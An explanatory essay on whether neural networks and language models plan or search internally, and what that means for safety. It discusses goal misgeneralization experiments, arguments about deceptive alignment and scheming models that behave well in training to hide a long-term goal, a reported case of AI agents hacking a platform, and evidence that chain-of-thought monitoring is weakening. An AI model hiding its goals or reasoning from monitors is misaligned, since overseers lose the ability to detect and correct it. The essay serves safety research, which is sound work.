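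In the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where the models had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. This happened even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which therefore seem to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism. The effect on "a" was close to zero, presumably because "a" is the default and requires no planning.

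A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this objection is harder to make about another test, in which the model had to write "is" rather than "are" before the number 1. The larger models also passed this test, while smaller ones could do the subtraction and still write "there are 1 dog".

### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" in advance and built the second line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines. The largest model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme, but it usually represented little about the second line's ending when it began that line. Near the end of the line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line's last word.

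To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features control the ending. They then removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often with both, so the earlier words in the altered lines had not made it more likely. In rare cases, the largest models planned a short phrase. For example, the feature for "night" was active before they wrote "in the night".

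Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning backwards is hard to learn, so models start doing it only after they run out of simpler ways to reduce their error. Next-token training also gives the model the correct "an" even when it would have predicted something else. A model that has to continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, may be under more pressure to plan.

Each of these plans concerns a single upcoming word or sound. They are closer to look-ahead than to search, because none of the experiments shows a model comparing possible endings.

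Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, May 2026) tested whether language models writing rhyming couplets use the information that a probe can read from their activations. They studied Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters at the line break, just before the second line begins. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations there than from those a word later. They then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B changed its ending to match, in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded and kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, although the same information was available at the line break.

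The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Size alone can't explain the contrast, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to follow a complete hidden plan either. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) probed models' activations on 12 datasets for later steps and final answers as the models reasoned, and concluded that they had no global plan.

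### How hard a problem can a model solve at once?

These were fairly small models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, tested one of OpenAI's strongest models on 37 benchmarks, with instructions not to plan and to begin with the final answer. The model used no reasoning tokens. Its accuracy was far above that of the earlier GPT-5.5 on many tasks, though not on all:

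| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

The post also estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to just the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all scored zero, lowers this to 19 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the same calculation gives a minute and a half.

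The time a person needs is also only a rough guide to how many sequential steps a model must take, because a person may spend minutes reading a long question that a network processes all at once. In KenKen, where each number constrains the others, Astra's success rate reaches 50% only on puzzles that take people about 15 to 30 seconds.

Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, found that adding a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited. For Astra, a count to 500 raised the mathematics score by 12 points but had no clear effect on several other tasks. Because the count is part of the prompt, the network processes all of it in parallel. The extra tokens allow more computation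 within each layer but don't add layers, so they don't increase the number of steps that can each depend on the one before.

### What can go into the weights

Many questions don't require written steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports 68% to 95% accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science with answers of at most 32 tokens. A model can store facts, familiar patterns and rules that apply across a whole domain. Training can also merge a sequence of steps into one if the sequence recurs often enough, as happened with the shortcuts in the string-replacement task.

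Storing two facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models, including GPT-4o, pairs of invented facts. A pair might be that Anna's sister is Maria and that Maria lives in Lima. The models couldn't answer questions like where Anna's sister lives without written reasoning, though they sometimes could when one of the two facts was a real one they already knew. Writing "Maria" first would split the question into two look-ups.

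Without written reasoning, a model's serial depth limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the longest computation that particular models can do without readable intermediate steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can make a handful of written tokens or hidden steps enough for tasks that require long chains of dependent steps.

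Current models may be capable of many more silent reasoning steps than they now manage. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) again used graphs with equal arms and asked only for the first point on the path. Models trained only on the answer managed a few silent steps, while models also trained to predict each intermediate point internally managed several times as many. The low scores in mathematics don't show how much arithmetic a model could do in one forward pass, because PaceReasoner rewarded only the final answer and gave the model no help with the intermediate steps.

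## What the difference means for risk

Much of the interest in learned search comes from a concern about safety. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network that searches could turn a flaw in its training into skilled pursuit of the wrong end. Put briefly, the argument runs:

1. A network that searches needs an objective by which to rank its options.
2. Training judges only what the network does, so it may instil an objective that merely coincided with the intended one during training.
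3. Search can find effective plans in situations that never came up in training.
4. So when the two objectives come apart, the network will competently pursue the wrong one.

In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things do equally well there. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the blue door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to something red. (It might also get lost, which would be a less worrying failure.)

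Training can't tell these agents apart because it never examines a learned objective directly. Let O_base be the objective that training optimizes, O_mesa the objective the network has learned, and π_θ the policy of a network with weights θ. Then

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

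The learned objective, O_mesa, affects the training score only through the policy it leads to, so any learned objective that produces the same behaviour on the training data gets the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a wrong objective might help in training. An agent with exactly the intended goal would have to work out at runtime how everything else affects that goal. In their example, a child who cares only about passing on genes has to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. People don't need this reasoning because evolution gave them a direct dislike of pain. Such a proxy goal is a stored answer inside an agent that searches. It saves runtime compute, but like the maze table it can become wrong when circumstances change.

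### Search without a separate goal

The evidence that networks can learn to search is much better than the evidence that they store an objective. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found where the network stores its plans and how its weights extend them, but they found no separate goal that it uses to rank them. As far as anyone has found, its "goal" of getting boxes onto targets consists largely of filters that start paths at those squares.

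Erik Jenner draws a similar conclusion about Leela in his post on the chess study. He writes that the safety argument concerns general-purpose search with a "goal slot", a compact representation of the objective that could be swapped for a different one. He thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have one, though his team didn't explicitly look for it.

Each network trained on a single game whose goal never changed, so it had little need to store the goal separately from the methods for reaching it. An agent that receives a different goal with each task has to represent the current one somehow. So although the networks show that search doesn't require a separately stored goal, they are weak evidence about what a general-purpose agent would learn.

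### Wrong goals without search

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

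Other agents failed in similar ways. One had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

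All these agents were feedforward networks, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their definition depends only on behaviour. If τ is a record of what a policy does, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first expression gives the probability of the behaviour if the policy pursues some reward R, and the second gives it if the policy follows some fixed rule d with no goal. The η terms are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little of the intended reward but the first expression is larger than the second. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started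 elsewhere.

The maze table would probably count as goal-directed too. If someone moves the exit, the table still gives the shortest route to the old corner from any square, and it does this without search.

Variety in training can correct a wrong goal if it separates the intended goal from the features that usually accompany it. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, which made the agent competent, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found them anywhere in the level. In a maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the goal could appear across quite a large region during training.

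Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, had made the same point with a thought experiment. A lunar lander trains with landing pads that are always red, and learns a short list of rules for firing its thrusters according to where the red ground is. If the real pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater. Barnett argued that such a list could become very capable if each rule could call on complicated subroutines, some of which might search. The mistake would still be in the rule that chose the subroutine.

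Hubinger answered in the comments that this agent is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He thought an agent robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett replied that the label matters in practice, because an inspection tool built on the assumption that a network has a single well-defined objective could miss the faulty rule. Hubinger expected a fixed list of rules to be fairly easy to interpret, and worried more about objectives that change as a result of the agent's own optimization.

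### How much search adds

Barnett is right that a wrong goal doesn't require search, and experiments in CoinRun have since confirmed this. But Hubinger's point about robustness still holds. Suppose someone moves the maze's exit and walls, and the walker still heads for the old corner. A walker that uses the old table will soon hit a new wall and stay there, while one that searches with an up-to-date map will find a new route to the wrong corner. Search therefore lets the walker pursue the wrong goal through more kinds of change, although it doesn't cause the error.

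That advantage depends on how well the search works in unfamiliar conditions, and learned search has a mixed record there. The Sokoban agent coped with more boxes than it had trained on but lost track of long routes, and the chess network's habits sometimes override its look-ahead. Even MuZero's attached search could compensate only for small changes in its environment. These limits offer little reassurance about current language-model agents, because those agents handle a far wider range of tasks than these game players.

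### Are amortized agents safer?

Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, argues that amortized agents are likely to be "much safer overall" than direct optimizers. With enough compute, a direct optimizer's behaviour can differ arbitrarily from its past behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on its reward function. An amortized agent generalizes from actions that worked in training, so he expects it to act much as it did before, even in new situations. Developers can influence its behaviour through the training data as well as the reward. If unsafe actions are rare in the data, better training should make the agent safer, because the agent will match the data more closely. He also expects amortized agents to have fewer sudden jumps in ability.

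Staying close to past behaviour isn't always safe, though. The CoinRun agent ran to the right, as it always had, but the coin had moved, so this was the wrong thing to do. One reader of Millidge's post also pointed out that developers mostly use extra compute in reinforcement learning to give an agent more experience. With enough exploration, that experience will include the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and removing them from the data could be as hard as keeping a search away from them. Another reader asked how anyone could use scaling laws measured in familiar situations to predict errors in unfamiliar ones. Millidge's claim that such errors are predictable seems the weakest part of his case, since nobody can list in advance all the situations an agent might meet.

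Millidge himself noted that an amortized model might contain a direct optimizer, which would lead people to overestimate its safety. He thought this would be difficult within a single forward pass, because a fixed number of layers limits iteration, but more feasible across several linked passes. Reasoning models now generate and compare options across many passes, so his concern applies to the most capable systems in use.

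Mixed systems can have both problems. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to score a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning on those scores amortizes the optimization, while sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is a search at runtime. Both methods optimize against the same imperfect scorer, so both can find bad answers that score well. One commenter noted that the damage from too much optimization follows a different mathematical curve in each case, so a safety measure tuned for one method may not suit the other. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mixture of this general kind, consisting mostly of amortization.

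### Speed, simplicity and hidden goals

A model's wrong goal would be harder to detect if the goal were long-term and the model behaved well in training only to further it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. During training, such a model behaves like one with the intended goal, so researchers have tried to work out which kind of model is more likely to come out of training. Their arguments mostly concern the pressures for short descriptions and for fast answers, which also affect whether a network learns to search.

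Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Models with different goals then need much the same world model and procedure, so which model is simpler depends mainly on their objectives. A model with the intended goal has to store that goal, which may be complicated, while a model with a hidden goal can store almost any simple long-term aim and use its world model to work out which behaviour training rewards. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the hidden goal.

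A preference for speed, by contrast, works against deceptive models, because a model with a hidden goal has to do extra reasoning before it acts. *Deception?* proposes using this in training, since a process that favours programs with less computation may be less likely to select deceptive ones. Hubinger doubts that this is practical for developers, and calls a bias towards speed "extremely uncompetitive". His main evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly made the worst predictions on new data. This evidence is ambiguous, because a model with fewer parameters both has a shorter description and does less computation.

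In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines a feedforward network that can take 10,000 serial steps per input, and supposes that a model with a hidden goal needs at least ten of them, or 0.1%, to conclude that it should do well in training. Storing a more complicated goal might take a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%, because a capable model already has concepts such as honesty in its world model. As a share of the total, the extra computation thus looks a thousand times larger than the parameters saved by having a simpler goal.

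The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is very rough, and Carlsmith says both effects could be too small to affect what training produces. He also suggests that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Training could then remove the hidden goal that originally led to that conclusion, in which case amortization would preserve the good behaviour without the goal.

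Part of the disagreement is about what speed means. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) defines it as how few steps a program takes on an average input, and argues that speed and simplicity together work against deception. In a network with a fixed number of layers, every input takes the same time, so extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it displaces something useful. A length penalty on written reasoning is closer to a preference for high average speed. Hubinger expects such a preference to discourage the extra reasoning on easy inputs but not necessarily on hard ones.

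Hubinger and colleagues also identified a drawback of time pressure in 2019. Time pressure makes a network less likely to search, but if the network searches anyway, the pressure favours quick proxy goals over the intended one. These arguments are all theoretical. They give reasons to expect training to push in one direction or the other, but they don't measure how strong either push is.

### Tests at a single runtime budget

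One test can measure a purely amortized policy's ability on a given task, but the ability of a system that can search depends on how much compute it uses at runtime. Leela, for example, plays far better with its search program than without it, though the weights are the same. If evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities with little compute, they may miss what it can do for a user who gives it more.

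McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five tests, and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
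|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly rose even with over 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains there varied widely between models.

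In separate hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test that keeps its old token budget can therefore understate the abilities of newer models by more than it understated those of earlier ones.

These gains also depend on whether the model finds out that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The scoring counted a task as solved if any submission was right. That suits settings where a correct answer is easy to recognize, but it overstates performance where the user has to choose an answer without knowing which is right.

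Spending more doesn't always improve results. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success at hacking tasks rose with the budget. But on a test of security incident investigation, doubling one model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that small changes in prompts, supporting software or token budgets can reverse a reported result. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report ability as a curve across budgets rather than a single score. Such a curve shows how capable a model is, but not which goal it will pursue with that ability.

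### Reading the reasoning

When a language model works through a problem in writing, people or other models can read what it wrote. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for this to be a useful safeguard. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produces the answer. A monitor must also detect harmful behaviour in the text, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

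In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and said the model could do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it said the model's reasoning was still legible and informative. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, so a duty to disclose may not be enough to make developers preserve readable reasoning.

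One possible cause is a change in architecture. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that a technique behind Astra's improved performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Press reports describe the technique as recurrent depth, which runs some layers repeatedly before producing each token, much as the Sokoban network does before each move. OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this. In Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable.

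Each extra pass through the layers increases opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of how long a model can compute without readable steps. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less opaque serial depth than models that use all their weights.

Hubinger is sceptical that written reasoning provides any transparency, because the text is an output like any other and training doesn't guarantee that it describes what happens inside the network. His objection is strongest for tasks that a model can do in a few passes. If a task needs more serial steps than the network can carry out without writing, it has to do some of the work in the text. Even then, the text may leave out steps. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that if a written argument skips over a long serial calculation, no shallow grader can check the missing step without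 redoing the work, and the same limit applies to a fast, simple monitor.

Text can also come after the computation it appears to describe. *MicroLens* (2026) used tools that translate a network's internal activations into words to study Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. To answer one question, the model had to identify the country where a celebrity was born and then name its capital. At the question mark, one tool ranked "Canberra" first by layer 25 of 34, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. The model probably first reached the answer without the written steps. This case also shows that the right tools can sometimes make silent computation readable.

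Silent plans usually take much more work to read. Taufeeque and colleagues needed probes trained specifically for the Sokoban agent's network to read its plans. A policy that follows a stored rule may have no plan to find. The CoinRun agent's ordinary play could not show whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues found out by moving the coin.

Training models to answer briefly saves tokens, but it also moves reasoning from the text into the weights and activations, where monitors can't read it directly.

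### Editing a goal

Search could make a system easier to correct. If a network that searches stored its goal in one place, developers might be able to correct that goal without retraining, just as someone who uses a map to find a way out of a maze will take a different route if a new exit is marked on it.

The edit is harder to make in an efficient search. A*, for example, decides what to explore next by estimating the distance left to the goal. If someone changes the destination but leaves the old estimates in place, the program will keep exploring in the wrong direction. A learned search that generates only a few plans before choosing one would have the same problem, because habits formed under the old goal would determine which plans it generates. The edit would also require a replaceable goal. Nobody has found one in the Sokoban network, and Jenner doubts that one exists in Leela. Researchers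 have redirected the Sokoban agent by editing its current plan, but that changes one route without changing what the agent will try to do in the next level.

Designers could instead provide the search themselves and train a separate part of the system to predict the intended reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this to make the objective explicit, but they warn that the learned prediction could still be wrong outside the training conditions.

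Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. To test whether the actor had the same goal, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. Correcting the critic in the finished agent would not have changed its behavior, because the actor chooses moves without it. A search program guided by the critic would have stopped at the wall, whether or not the coin was there.
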